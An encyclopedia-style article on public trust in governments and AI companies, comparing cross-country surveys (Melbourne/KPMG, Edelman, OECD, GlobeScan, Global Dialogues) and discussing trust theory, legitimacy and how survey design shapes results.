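# Public trust in governments that use AI and in AI companies

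## What trust means here, and the three roles of the state

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) institutions is people's willingness to rely on the governments and companies that build, run and regulate the technology. Companies make most of the well-known systems. Public authorities use automated systems to check who qualifies for children's allowances, pick out vacancies for jobseekers, look for tax fraud and forecast crime (Lahusen, Maggetti and Slavkovik, 2024, *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance*). Governments also write the rules for AI, and some pay for models of their own. In surveys by researchers, polling firms and international organisations across dozens of countries, trust varies by country, by use and by the role the state plays.

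The answers also differ because researchers use the same words for different things. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that researchers often use "perception", "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably. The word "trust" appeared more than 100 times in the average paper, though only about a tenth of the papers were specifically about trust.

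### Trust and the words near it

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a management paper about trust between two people at work, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to do something that matters to oneself. The definition applies whether or not one can monitor or control the other party. Trust in an institution is, by extension, a willingness to rely on it because one expects it to act competently and in one's interest. Someone who sends medical records to a disability office is vulnerable in this sense because she could lose income if the office misreads them.

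Trust also depends on the task. Philosophers often write it as a three-part relation, "A trusts B to do X", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses in its entry *Trust*. A person may trust the tax authority to calculate her bill but not to keep her data private. If a survey question doesn't name the task, each respondent has to assume one.

Some theorists distinguish trust from confidence. Mayer and his co-authors, following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, say that people trust when they see the risk of relying on someone and choose to do so anyway. People who never consider an alternative have confidence instead. By that test, many dealings with the state involve confidence at most, since someone who can claim benefits from only one office never makes that choice. Pollsters mostly treat the two words as near synonyms.

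Acceptance is willingness to see AI used or to use it oneself, and use is behaviour. People can accept or use AI without trusting it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a 47-country survey, found that 66% of people used AI regularly and 72% accepted its use, while 54% were wary of trusting it. At least one respondent in five must therefore have been both a regular user and wary.

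Suppose an employment office sorts applicants with an algorithm supplied by a private firm. A jobseeker suspects that the office is careless with her data and that the sorting is crude, but she still fills in the form because her payments depend on it. She will look like a satisfied user in the office's statistics. As Mayer and colleagues noted, people may cooperate without trust if they have no alternative or if some outside control protects them.

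An institution's trustworthiness is separate from whether people trust it. People can trust an institution that does not deserve it, or distrust one that does, so opinion surveys cannot show that a government or company handles AI well. More trust is also not always better. Lahusen and colleagues argue for "watchful trust", saying that conditional distrust, voiced through proper channels, helps prevent misconduct.

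### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Earlier research gave many reasons why one party seems worth trusting and another does not, and Mayer and his co-authors sorted them into three judgements. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles which that person finds acceptable. Each can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust.

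Anyone who tries a large AI model can see the technical ability of the company that trained it. A ministry that buys software has less to show, but ability is specific to a domain, and the ministry may know far more about disability law. The company starts at a disadvantage on benevolence, because the definition excludes the profit motive. The state has a public mandate, but a given citizen may not feel its goodwill, because an official who must treat every claimant by the same rules, or whose job is to find fraud, offers little personal attachment. Either side could have the advantage on integrity. Someone who objects to profit as a ruling principle will rate a company's integrity lower, however consistently it follows that principle. A state publishes its principles in law, which also makes it easier to notice when it breaks them.

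General surveys suggest that people doubt governments' ability more than their motives. Edelman's *Trust Amid Insularity* (2026), based on the public relations firm's yearly online poll on trust in institutions, gives net scores for competence and ethics in 26 countries. A negative score means that unfavourable views prevail. Among the poorest quarter of respondents, government scored −36 for competence and −14 for ethics, while business scored 3 and 11. Among the richest quarter, government scored −19 and 1, while business scored 26 and 29. Business therefore led by 39 to 45 points on competence and by 25 to 28 on ethics. The questions concerned business and government in general, so the scores are only background to how people judge either one on AI.

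In the 1995 model, people who know little about a party rely on their general propensity to trust, and their early judgements depend on the party's reputation for integrity, because evidence of benevolence takes time to build up. Few people have dealt with an AI regulator or a company's safety team, so when pollsters ask about these bodies, respondents probably rely largely on a general feeling about government or business.

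### Deployer, overseer, builder

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, observes in *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* that debate about AI mostly treats governments as regulators or investors, although they also develop and use AI. Three roles of the state matter for trust.

| Role | What the state does | A question that fits |
|---|---|---|
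| Deployer | Puts an AI system to use and answers for its results, whoever built it | Do you trust the benefits agency to use AI when it checks your claim? |
| Overseer | Sets rules for AI, tests it or enforces the law on it | Do you trust the government to keep AI companies within the law? |
| Builder | Develops or commissions a model, directly or through a public university | Do you trust the government to make an AI model you could rely on? |

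The question "Do you trust the government on AI?" could be about the state as a user, a regulator or a developer of AI. Someone who dreads an automated benefits check may still want a strong regulator, and someone comfortable with both may doubt that a ministry can build a good model.

Published surveys often mix the roles. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, drew on a 2018 poll of 2,000 US adults that measured confidence in some bodies to develop AI and in others to manage its development and use. When the poll asked both questions about the same body, they averaged the answers, which makes the chart clearer but hides any difference between trust in that body as a builder and as an overseer. The 47-country survey asked about confidence in bodies to "develop and use" AI, which combines the roles of builder and deployer.

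*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) treats government as the rule-maker and companies as the developers. In its 2023 US data, people who trusted government more were more likely to favour regulation, while people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support restrictions. People can therefore trust an overseer and still be suspicious of the technology.

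The roles also pull against each other inside the state. A government must protect citizens from harmful algorithms and is tempted to use algorithms to save money. *AI governance in the public sector*, *AI governance in the public sector*

 calls this a "tragic double bind": the state has to govern algorithms while governing by them. Many governments have resolved it in their own favour. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that states increasingly regulate AI in the market without accounting for their own use of it, and argued that the public sector should meet a higher standard because it exercises public power.

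Building AI can help or hurt a government's ability to oversee it. *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023) argues for "public AI" partly on the ground that it gives public bodies the expertise they need to regulate. But a government promoting its own model has a reason to regulate it leniently. A public model may also depend on a private supplier's work, which makes the line between state and company less clear.

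### Why people might trust a state and a company differently

Dissatisfied customers can cancel a subscription, which limits what they can lose and gives the company a reason to behave. Welfare claimants cannot switch to a rival office, and nobody chooses their police force. Public-sector AI can affect people who never chose to deal with it, as *Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification* (2024) points out. Lahusen and colleagues add that authorities are often sole providers, have privileged access to personal data and make binding decisions.

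The political theorist Russell Hardin based his account of trust on reasons of this kind. He held that a party is trustworthy when it takes the other side's interests into account because it has an interest in keeping the relationship going. A firm that needs repeat customers could meet that condition more easily than a government office whose users cannot go elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that this is only reliability, because a party can keep a relationship going while ignoring interests that the other side does not know are at stake. A company that pleases its users while quietly exploiting their data would be an example.

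People also have less freedom to leave a company when somebody else chooses the supplier. Patients, workers and claimants cannot replace a system that a hospital, employer or ministry has bought, because only the buyer can switch suppliers.

States also have the advantage of answering to voters and courts, while companies answer chiefly to customers and shareholders, though courts bind companies too. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that a bureaucracy's democratic legitimacy depends on a chain of responsibility in which every human decision-maker is answerable to elected officials. *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* looks to public law for a response to automated decisions, after the controversy over an algorithm that generated British school-leaving grades. The OECD holds that governments have a greater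 duty of care than companies because they serve the public interest with public money.

It is less clear how much these advantages matter to an individual. A single vote covers every policy at once, and the next election may be years away. The people affected by a welfare algorithm may be too few to swing an election, and a foreigner facing an automated immigration check usually has no vote. Court cases cost money and mostly come after the harm.

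The sharpest difference between the state and companies is the power to coerce. A state can stop someone's income, fine them or lock them up, so a mistaken AI output does more harm when the state uses it than when a shopping site does. That is a reason to trust the state less as a deployer. But an overseer needs the same power, because a body that can't force a company to withdraw a product offers no more than the company's own promise. Theory therefore gives no single prediction for the trust gap, which is the share of people who trust companies minus the share who trust government on the same question in the same survey. It does give reason to expect the gap to vary with the state's role and with how much power the state has over the respondent.

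### Legitimacy

Legitimacy concerns the right to decide. Someone may distrust the tax office and still accept that it is entitled to collect taxes, or trust a software company but think it has no right to set taxes.

*Political Legitimacy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. In the sociological sense, which comes from Max Weber, an authority is legitimate if people believe in its right to rule because of tradition, a leader's charisma or faith in the law. In the normative sense, it is legitimate if its power is in fact justified. John Rawls is concerned with justifying coercion. For Joseph Raz, an authority is justified when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. An expert AI regulator might plausibly pass this test.

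Surveys are direct evidence of legitimacy only in the sociological sense. David Beetham's objection to Weber brings that sense somewhat closer to the normative one. He argued that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, and that their believing it legitimate is not enough. On that view, whether a regulator meets the standards people hold matters more than whether a poll shows that they approve of it.

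Political scientists commonly divide legitimacy into input, throughput and output. Input is the say people have, through elections or consultation. Throughput is whether the process in between is open, fair and accountable. Output is what the authority achieves. Lahusen and colleagues similarly sort the values that make public institutions trustworthy into qualities such as competence and democratic participation, procedures such as transparency, and results such as effectiveness and justice. An AI system that pays benefits faster may improve output but damage throughput if nobody can explain its refusals.

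### How surveys move the answers

Small choices in a questionnaire can shift the results by more than the differences researchers want to explain. Wording is one such choice. When Zhang and colleagues compared the US public with AI researchers, the public had rated its "confidence" in each organization and the researchers their "trust". Results also depend on which organization is named. On a scale from 0 to 3, the public gave the US military 1.56, among its highest ratings, while AI researchers working in the United States gave it 0.73. "The government" may bring to mind the army, a benefits clerk or the party in power. "Companies" is just as vague. In Edelman's figures, 75% of Canadians trusted companies based in Canada and 44% trusted foreign ones.

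Answer scales differ too. A four-point scale has no midpoint, so respondents must choose between trust and distrust. Edelman uses a nine-point scale and counts the top four points as trust, so a respondent at the midpoint does not count as trusting. By that measure, Edelman (2026) put trust in business at 64% and in government at 53% across 28 countries. The 47-country survey includes people who are unsure among the "wary", so wariness there is broader than distrust.

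"Don't know" answers can distort comparisons in a less obvious way. Suppose 40 people in 100 trust the government with AI, 55 distrust it and 5 don't know, while 40 trust companies, 40 distrust them and 20 don't know. Counting everyone gives a trust gap of zero. Dropping the undecided gives 50% trust in companies and 42% in government, an eight-point gap, though nobody's opinion has changed. Net trust, the share who trust a body minus the share who distrust it, is zero for companies and −15 for government. Zhang and colleagues gave undecided respondents the average score, which doesn't change the average but treats people without a view as if they held a typical one.

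Many of these surveys recruit and interview people online, so they miss people without internet access and may over-represent those at ease with technology. Gillespie and colleagues found more trust in AI among younger, university-educated, better-paid and AI-trained people. A sample with too many of them will overstate trust, probably most in countries where many people are offline. Weighting corrects only for traits that pollsters measure, such as age or region. In some countries, respondents may also hesitate to criticise the government to a stranger.

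Comparing two answers from the same people reduces some of these problems, since a sample that is too trusting of one body will often be too trusting of the other. The gap between the two answers is therefore usually safer evidence than either level of trust alone. Survey experiments go further by randomly assigning respondents different versions of a question or scenario, so that researchers can attribute differences in the answers to the version. These experiments are still fairly rare. Of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 12.4% relied on them and nearly 60% relied on ordinary surveys.

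## Cross-country surveys that ask about governments and companies together

Few surveys ask the same people, in the same words, whether they trust governments and companies with AI. The broadest is the 47-country study by Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG partly funded it, and the team states that it did the research independently.

### How the Melbourne study worked

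Between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, 48,340 adults answered an online questionnaire, 1,001 to 1,098 in each country. The researchers recruited them from panels of people who had agreed to take surveys, and matched each national sample to official statistics on age, gender and region. Professionals translated the questions into local languages, and other translators put them back into English to catch changes of meaning. The researchers excluded respondents who answered too quickly or failed attention checks.

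Gillespie and colleagues did not match the samples on education. About 87% of the Indian respondents and 82% of the Egyptian ones had a university degree, compared with 31% of the German ones. The Chinese, Egyptian and Nigerian samples were also more urban than those countries' populations, and in eight countries the researchers could not find enough people over 65. When they reran their main comparisons with age and education held constant, the differences between countries remained.

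The study uses the International Monetary Fund's classification to sort its countries into 30 advanced economies and 17 emerging ones. The labels are only a rough guide to income, since the emerging group includes wealthy countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) alongside India and Nigeria. The study surveyed about 1,000 people in each country, so Costa Rica counts as much as India, and the group averages describe a typical country better than a typical person.

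### One question about five institutions

Respondents rated their confidence in five kinds of institution "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public" on a five-point scale from very low to very high. The five included big technology companies, such as Apple, Google, Huawei, Meta, OpenAI and Tencent, and commercial organisations, such as retailers and banks. The study combines the bottom two answers into "low" and the top two into "high", and keeps "moderate" separate.

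| Institution | Advanced economies: low / moderate / high (%) | Emerging economies: low / moderate / high (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | 15 / 35 / 50 | 12 / 30 / 58 |
| Healthcare institutions | 22 / 37 / 41 | 20 / 33 / 47 |
| Big technology companies | 36 / 34 / 30 | 16 / 29 / 55 |
| Commercial organisations | 40 / 37 / 23 | 25 / 36 / 39 |
| Government | 42 / 32 / 26 | 35 / 26 / 39 |

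Besides mixing "develop" and "use", the question has two weaknesses. First, it names no task, and respondents probably had different tasks in mind when they answered it. For the questions on attitudes to AI, the researchers had shown each person a randomly chosen description of generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. Someone who has just read about cancer diagnosis may judge "government" differently from someone who has just read about software that ranks job applicants. Second, "moderate" could mean "I would rely on them, with some reservations" or "I have no strong view", and a large part of the result depends on which of these respondents meant.

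### Working out the trust gap

In advanced economies, 58% of respondents have moderate or high confidence in government (32% moderate and 26% high), compared with 64% for big technology companies and 60% for commercial organisations. If moderate confidence counts as trust, more respondents therefore trust companies than government.

The share of respondents with high confidence is 26% for government, 30% for big technology and 23% for commercial organisations. On this measure, big technology still leads government, but commercial organisations fall behind it.

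| Trust gap (companies minus government, in points) | Moderate or high confidence | High confidence only |
|---|---|---|
| Big technology, advanced economies | +6 | +4 |
| Commercial organisations, advanced economies | +2 | −3 |
| Big technology, emerging economies | +19 | +16 |
| Commercial organisations, emerging economies | +10 | 0 |

In emerging economies, people trust commercial organisations such as banks and retailers with AI more than they trust government, by 10 points, but this lead disappears without the moderate answers. Opinion is more divided about government, for which 26% chose the middle option, against 36% for commercial organisations. The same table can therefore support a report that people in emerging economies trust these businesses more than government with AI, or that they trust the two equally.

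Net trust here means the share of people with high confidence minus the share with low confidence. In advanced economies it is −16 points for government, −17 for commercial organisations and −6 for big technology companies. In emerging economies it is +4, +14 and +39. By this measure, people in emerging economies trust commercial organisations more than governments, because fewer people have low confidence in them. Only the lead of big technology companies holds on every measure, and it is modest in advanced economies.

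Emerging and advanced economies differ more in their confidence in companies than in government. The share of people with moderate or high confidence is 20 percentage points higher in emerging economies for big technology companies, 15 points higher for commercial organisations and 7 points higher for government.

People trust universities and healthcare institutions far more than they trust government or big technology companies. In advanced economies, 85% have at least moderate confidence in universities and research institutions, 27 points more than in government and over four times the gap between government and big technology. Many universities and hospitals are public bodies or are largely publicly funded, so people who rate "government" poorly are probably thinking of ministers and ministries, not of everything the state pays for.

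### Countries that depart from the average

In Norway, Singapore, India, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and China, between 65% and 90% of people have at least moderate confidence in their government on AI. Of these countries, Norway and Singapore differ most from their group, the advanced economies. People there also trust AI systems more than people in the United States and Japan do. On the study's seven-point scale, Norway scores 4.4 and Singapore 4.3, compared with 3.8 for the United States and 3.5 for Japan.

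Confidence in government is high in China, India and Saudi Arabia, but confidence in big technology companies is slightly higher, with more than 90% of people having at least moderate confidence in them. Because nearly everyone in these countries expresses confidence in both, a lead of a few points is weak evidence of which one people would choose.

In 13 countries, including the United States, Japan and Argentina, at least half of respondents have low confidence in their government. The highest share is 67%. Americans are unusual in also being sceptical of big technology companies, although many of the biggest are American. The share of Americans who have confidence in these companies is between France's 60% and New Zealand's 46%, the lowest figure that Gillespie and colleagues quote.

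People in New Zealand have more confidence in government than in big technology companies, the reverse of the average for advanced economies. More than half must have moderate or high confidence in government, because New Zealand is not one of the 13 countries where at least half have low confidence. Only 46% have that much confidence in big technology companies.

### What other surveys find

Edelman's yearly barometer measures trust in general, not trust in AI, but its exact figures by country make it a useful check. The latest round surveyed 33,938 people in 28 countries in October and November 2025, asking whether they trust each institution "to do what is right". Trust in business is 11 points higher than trust in government on average, and the gap reaches 36 points in South Africa, 31 in Colombia and 29 in Kenya. Government is more trusted in only six countries: by 16 points in Singapore,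 by 12 in Saudi Arabia, and by 3 or fewer in China, Sweden, the UAE and South Korea. The order in the Melbourne study thus partly reflects how people see business and government on any subject.

People trust technology companies more than they trust AI. In Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025), 76% of people worldwide trusted technology companies to do what is right, but 49% trusted AI. Trust in AI was 72% in China and 32% in the United States. In the latest round, trust in the technology industry fell to 73%, still 20 points above trust in government.

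Edelman (2025) also ran a poll on AI itself, surveying 5,000 people in Brazil, China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in October 2025. In China 54% embraced the growing use of AI and 10% rejected it, while in the United States 17% embraced it and 49% rejected it. Britain and Germany were close to the American figures, and Brazil lay in between. In *Trust is the missing ingredient in the AI boom*, the firm's chief executive, Richard Edelman (2025), wrote that people were on average twice as likely to feel comfortable with their own employer using AI as with government using it, and one and a half times as likely as with business in general. These ratios imply that people were roughly a third more likely to be comfortable with business in general using AI than with government using it. This question is closer to the deployer role than the Melbourne one, since it concerns only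 the use of AI. Edelman's firm advises companies on their reputations, which is a reason for caution about his conclusion that employers should lead in building trust in AI, though not about the ratios.

*3 key findings from new report on generative AI use* (Nielsen, October 2025) summarises another poll, conducted in six countries, which points the same way. More people expected generative AI to improve than to worsen their dealings with search engines and social media companies. Pessimists outnumbered optimists about the national government, and by a wider margin about politicians and political parties. Science and healthcare did well, as universities and hospitals did in the Melbourne survey. However, respondents were predicting their own experience as users, and someone may expect a better search engine without trusting the company that runs it.

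GlobeScan, an opinion research consultancy, asks about AI companies on their own. More than 30,000 people in 33 markets rated 21 kinds of company on how well each fulfils its responsibilities to society compared with the others. In GlobeScan's *Technology, Computers, and AI* (2026), technology companies ranked second and AI companies eighth. GlobeScan's *Why AI Companies Face Uneven Societal Trust across Markets* shows AI companies ranking high in China and Kenya. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, technology companies rank near the top and AI companies much lower.

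The Melbourne question's category of big technology companies groups OpenAI with Apple and Google, whose phones and search engines people have used for years. If the public in English-speaking countries trusts AI companies less than technology companies, the question probably overstates trust in AI developers there. GlobeScan's ranking compares AI companies with airlines, brewers and oil producers but not with governments, and eighth place could reflect either a high or a low level of trust.

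The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, measures trust in AI chatbots separately from trust in the companies that build them. In 2025 it ran rounds of an online survey called Global Dialogues, each with about 1,000 people. Its *How the World Lives with AI* draws on seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. About 55% trusted chatbots and about 34% trusted AI companies. According to Agnew, the project's research director, 15.5% distrusted chatbots and 36.9% distrusted the companies. Net trust was about +40 for chatbots and about −2 for the companies.

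The wording may account for part of that difference. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* explains that respondents were asked whether chatbots act in people's best interests and whether companies do what is right. It is easier to judge whether a chatbot was helpful this morning than whether a distant corporation behaves rightly, which is also a more political question.

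The Collective Intelligence Project found that 37% of people thought AI would make better decisions for them than the politicians who represent them, and that 58% trust chatbots more than elected representatives. An archived newsletter, Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more*, instead describes the 58% as the share who trust their chatbot to act in their best interests, and gives 28% as the share for elected officials. These are different claims, and the newsletter's figures are easier to compare with other surveys. Its figure for elected officials is about 7 points below the 34.6% who trust AI companies. But elected officials are only one part of government, and the question was not about how they would handle AI.

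Global Dialogues also seems to over-represent AI enthusiasts. About 67% of its participants used AI for emotional support at least once a month, while only 51% of the Melbourne sample used AI tools for any purpose that often. AI use grew between the two surveys, but hardly enough to explain the difference. Each round of Global Dialogues also includes only about 1,000 people across some 70 countries, too few to learn much about any single country.

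Despite these differences, the surveys have two results in common. The most trusted groups come from research and medicine. They are universities and hospitals in the Melbourne survey, public research institutions and family doctors in Global Dialogues, and scientists in Edelman's list of trusted groups, at 76% compared with 49% for government leaders. Companies also tend to be trusted more than governments on average, usually by a modest margin.

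Edelman's and GlobeScan's results differ on the direction of general trust. Edelman found small rises for both business and government between late 2024 and late 2025. GlobeScan's *Trust in Crisis* (2026), which covers 16 countries, found that trust in every kind of institution fell from 2024 to 2025. Net trust in global companies fell almost to zero, and trust in national governments was close to its historic low. The two firms cover different countries, and GlobeScan asks about global companies, which people tend to trust less than the businesses they know. GlobeScan's answer scale also has no midpoint. A change of a point or two in either series is weak evidence about opinion on AI.

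### Why countries differ

**Income.** People in richer countries tend to be less optimistic about AI. The Economics Observatory, a website where economists explain research to the public, compared national income with polling by Ipsos. In every country with annual output per person below about $36,000, people on balance expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks. People in most richer countries were more cautious, with Singapore the clear exception. The article also cites a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries that suggests three reasons. People in poorer countries may see AI as a way to modernise quickly and make up for missing skills. Workers in richer countries know information technology better and so see more of its dangers. Generative AI also automates service work, which is more common in richer countries.

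All these reasons concern the technology, so they should raise confidence in everyone who handles it. But in the Melbourne data, they fit the figures for companies much better than those for governments. Of the 13 countries where at least half the people have low confidence in government on AI, four are emerging economies (Argentina, Colombia, Hungary and Romania) and nine are advanced. That is 24% of the emerging group and 30% of the advanced group, a small difference.

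The samples also exaggerate the effect of national income on trust. Within countries, richer people are more trusting. Edelman's average for trust in business, government, media and non-governmental organisations is 65% in the top quarter of incomes and 50% in the bottom quarter. In Nigeria the figures are 85% and 59%. Only 39% of Nigerians use the internet, and Edelman acknowledges that its online samples in such countries lean towards the young, urban and well-off. A sample with more poor Nigerians might still show more trust than Britain, where the average across all incomes is 44%, since even the poorest quarter of Nigerian respondents scored higher. But that quarter includes only people who were already online.

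General trust in government explains confidence in government on AI better than income does. Five of the six countries that stand out in the Melbourne study for high confidence are also in Edelman's survey, where they have the highest shares of people who trust their government to do what is right: Saudi Arabia (89%), China and the UAE (86% each), Singapore (76%) and India (75%). Seven of the 13 low-confidence countries are also in Edelman's survey, and in all seven that share is below half, ranging from 34% in Colombia to 47% in Argentina.

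The match is imperfect. France has the least trusted government in Edelman's survey, at 30%, and South Africa and Britain are not far above it, yet none of them is among the 13. This may be partly because "moderate confidence" is a lower bar than Edelman's, which excludes the midpoint. The French may also distinguish between trusting their government in general and trusting what it would do with AI. Trust also varies between public institutions. The OECD found that 40% of people across its member countries had high or moderately high trust in their national government and 43% had low or no trust, while the civil service, police and courts were trusted more.

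A single attitude may lie behind many of the answers. In a statistical model by Gillespie and colleagues, the strongest predictor of trust in AI systems, with a weight of 0.62, combined the belief that current laws make AI safe with confidence in the five kinds of institution. Expected benefits had a weight of 0.23, knowledge of AI 0.11 and perceived risks −0.08. Trust in institutions may lead people to trust AI, or people who like AI may rate everyone who works with it highly. The researchers warn that a survey taken at a single moment cannot establish cause.

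People who have watched their country get richer may credit both the state and business, and expect new technology to make it richer still. These surveys don't measure growth, but Edelman asks whether the next generation will be better off, which is a reasonable stand-in for the expectations that growth creates. The share who think so is 65% in Saudi Arabia and Nigeria, 63% in the UAE, 56% in China, 14% in Japan and 6% in France. Confidence in big technology companies follows a similar pattern.

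Hope for the next generation again matches trust in governments less well than trust in companies. Argentines are fairly hopeful (45%) but have little confidence in their government on AI, while Singaporeans are less hopeful (31%) but have a great deal. Changes over time don't support the idea any better. In China, hope fell by 13 points in one year while trust in government rose by 3, though in Nigeria both rose by 15. Trust built over decades of growth would not vanish within a year because of one bad forecast, so this evidence counts only against a close link.

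**Freedom to criticise the state.** Some people may praise their government because they fear the consequences of criticising it. Edelman leaves out questions in some countries so that neither the firm nor its respondents break local laws. In China and Thailand it did not ask whether institutions are competent and ethical, and it does not ask about political leaning in China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand or the UAE. Saudi Arabia, China and the UAE have the three most trusted governments in the survey.

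If people were afraid to criticise their government, this should raise ratings of government more than ratings of companies. Edelman's figures fit this explanation, since government scores higher than business in all three countries, against the general trend, but genuine satisfaction with the government would produce the same figures. Fear also explains less about the very high confidence in big technology companies, unless people see firms such as Tencent and Huawei as close to the state. It cannot explain why Norwegians, who can criticise their government freely, have confidence in it.

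A list experiment can estimate trust in government where people may not feel safe criticising it. One random half of respondents sees a few harmless statements, and the other half sees the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the government to use AI well". Each person reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals their answer to the sensitive one. The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people who agree with it. Neither Edelman nor the Melbourne team reports using this method. Until somebody does, the scores for government in China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE are best read as upper limits, and comparisons among countries where criticism is safe deserve more weight.

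**Where the companies come from.** Like Canadians, Chinese and German respondents trust companies from their own country more than foreign ones. In Edelman's survey, 90% of Chinese respondents trust companies based in China and 73% trust foreign ones, while in Germany the figures are 63% and 34%. Most well-known AI companies are American or Chinese. Outside the United States, 52% of people trust American companies, and outside China, 44% trust Chinese ones. New Zealanders who rate big technology companies are mostly rating foreign ones, while Chinese respondents may be thinking of domestic ones such as Tencent. The preference for domestic companies could therefore explain some of the gap in trust between New Zealand and China, but not Americans' doubts about companies from their own country.

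## What people expect when government agencies use AI

The Melbourne question about five institutions did not separate building AI from using it. In its latest trust survey, the OECD (2026) asked only about use by government agencies, and it asked about particular results, such as lower costs and fair treatment. Its list of institutions runs from parliaments and the police to the news media but includes no technology firm, bank or AI developer, so the survey cannot compare trust in governments with trust in companies. It shows how much people expect of government agencies that use AI, but not whether they would expect more or less of a bank that does.

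### Six expectations and four groups

More than 72,000 people in 36 countries answered the AI questions between September and December 2025. Thirty-three of the countries are OECD members, and the other three, Bulgaria, Croatia and Romania, are candidates to join. The United States did not take part. Most respondents came from online panels, as in the Melbourne study. In most countries the samples also had to match the population on education, so they should overrepresent graduates less than the Melbourne samples in India and Egypt did. The averages weight all countries equally.

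Respondents first read a short explanation of AI, which gave voice assistants and online recommendations as examples and mentioned that governments increasingly use the technology. They then rated, from 0 to 10, how confident they were that government agencies using AI in the future would meet six expectations. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) counts a rating of 6 or more as confidence, 5 as neutral and anything lower as a lack of confidence.

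| Expectation of government agencies that use AI | Confident (%) |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43 |
| Lower costs | 42 |
| Human oversight, and a human final say in critical areas | 37 |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35 |
| Openness about how and where agencies use AI | 34 |
| Protection of personal information | 32 |

People are more confident that AI will make government work better than that government will use it properly. The first belief concerns what political scientists call output legitimacy, and the second concerns throughput legitimacy. In Edelman's general scores, by contrast, people doubt governments' competence more than their ethics. Respondents may expect the improvement to come from the technology rather than from the government's competence, since even a badly run office might answer faster with good software.

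Expecting lower costs is also a doubtful sign of trust. A claimant may be sure that AI will save the state money because she thinks it will replace the staff who used to help her. Her answer to that survey question would still count as confidence.

In the same survey, 52% thought a public agency would use their data only for legitimate purposes, 20 points more than the share who expected agencies using AI to keep it safe. General distrust of how the state handles data therefore does not fully explain the low figure for personal information. However, the AI question also covers unauthorised access, so someone who trusts the agency but worries about hackers could answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

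The OECD then counts how many of the six expectations each person is confident about and sorts people into four groups. It calls those who are confident about five or six "very positive" (22%), three or four "moderately positive" (19%), one or two "moderately sceptical" (25%) and none "very sceptical" (35%; the total is 101% because of rounding). On average, people are confident about roughly 2.2 of the six expectations, which is the sum of the six percentages in the table.

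The cut-off at 6 may exaggerate the differences between these groups. Someone who answers 6 to every question counts as very positive, while someone who answers 5 every time counts as very sceptical. A person who gives two 10s and four 0s counts as only moderately sceptical. On each question, about a quarter of people chose the midpoint or "don't know", so only about a third actively doubt that services will be better tailored, and somewhat more than 40% doubt that agencies will protect their data. Some of the very sceptical are undecided, although the OECD describes the group as believing that none of the expectations will be met.

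The share of people who are very sceptical varies with age, education and gender. It is 24% among people aged 18 to 29 and 41% among those aged 50 or over. The share who are very positive hardly changes with age, so younger people are mostly less dismissive rather than more enthusiastic. Older people trust their national government slightly more than younger people do, so their doubts probably concern AI itself. Among people with little formal education, 42% are very sceptical, compared with 28% of the highly educated. The share is 38% among women and 31% among men.

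### Trusting people and trusting countries

People who trust their government tend to be more hopeful about its use of AI, but countries where trust is common are not reliably more hopeful than others. More than 40% of respondents are very sceptical in Bulgaria, Estonia, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Norway, Slovakia and the United Kingdom. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports that only 16% of Bulgarians and 27% of Latvians trust their national government, compared with 59% of Icelanders and 57% of Norwegians, the highest shares after Switzerland's. The Netherlands is not among these eight countries, although its tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud in the childcare benefits scandal.

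The two findings can be true at once. Suppose two countries, Northland and Southland, have 100 inhabitants each. In Northland 60 people trust the government, and in Southland 30 do.

| | Hopeful about government AI, among people who trust the government | Hopeful, among people who do not | Hopeful, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | 30 of 60 (50%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 38 of 100 |
| Southland | 21 of 30 (70%) | 21 of 70 (30%) | 42 of 100 |

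In both countries, people who trust the government are more than twice as likely to be hopeful as those who don't. Southland has half as much trust but is more hopeful, because something else makes its people more hopeful whether or not they trust the government. In real countries, that could be experience of digital services, press coverage of failures or knowledge of AI. Trust could still matter in Southland. If 60 of its people trusted the government and the percentages in each column stayed the same, 54 would be hopeful instead of 42.

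Trusting people tend to welcome government AI, but this pattern does not necessarily hold between countries. Norway is a trusting country, yet its figures suggest that its people do not welcome government AI. Experience with digital services does not guarantee support either. Estonia began building an AI assistant for its public services in 2022 and is still among the eight sceptical countries.

In the Melbourne data, by contrast, countries with high general trust in government tended to have high confidence in government on AI. This pattern depended heavily on China, India, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the UAE, none of which the OECD surveyed. Trust varies less among the countries it did survey, so other national differences can more easily hide the effect of trust.

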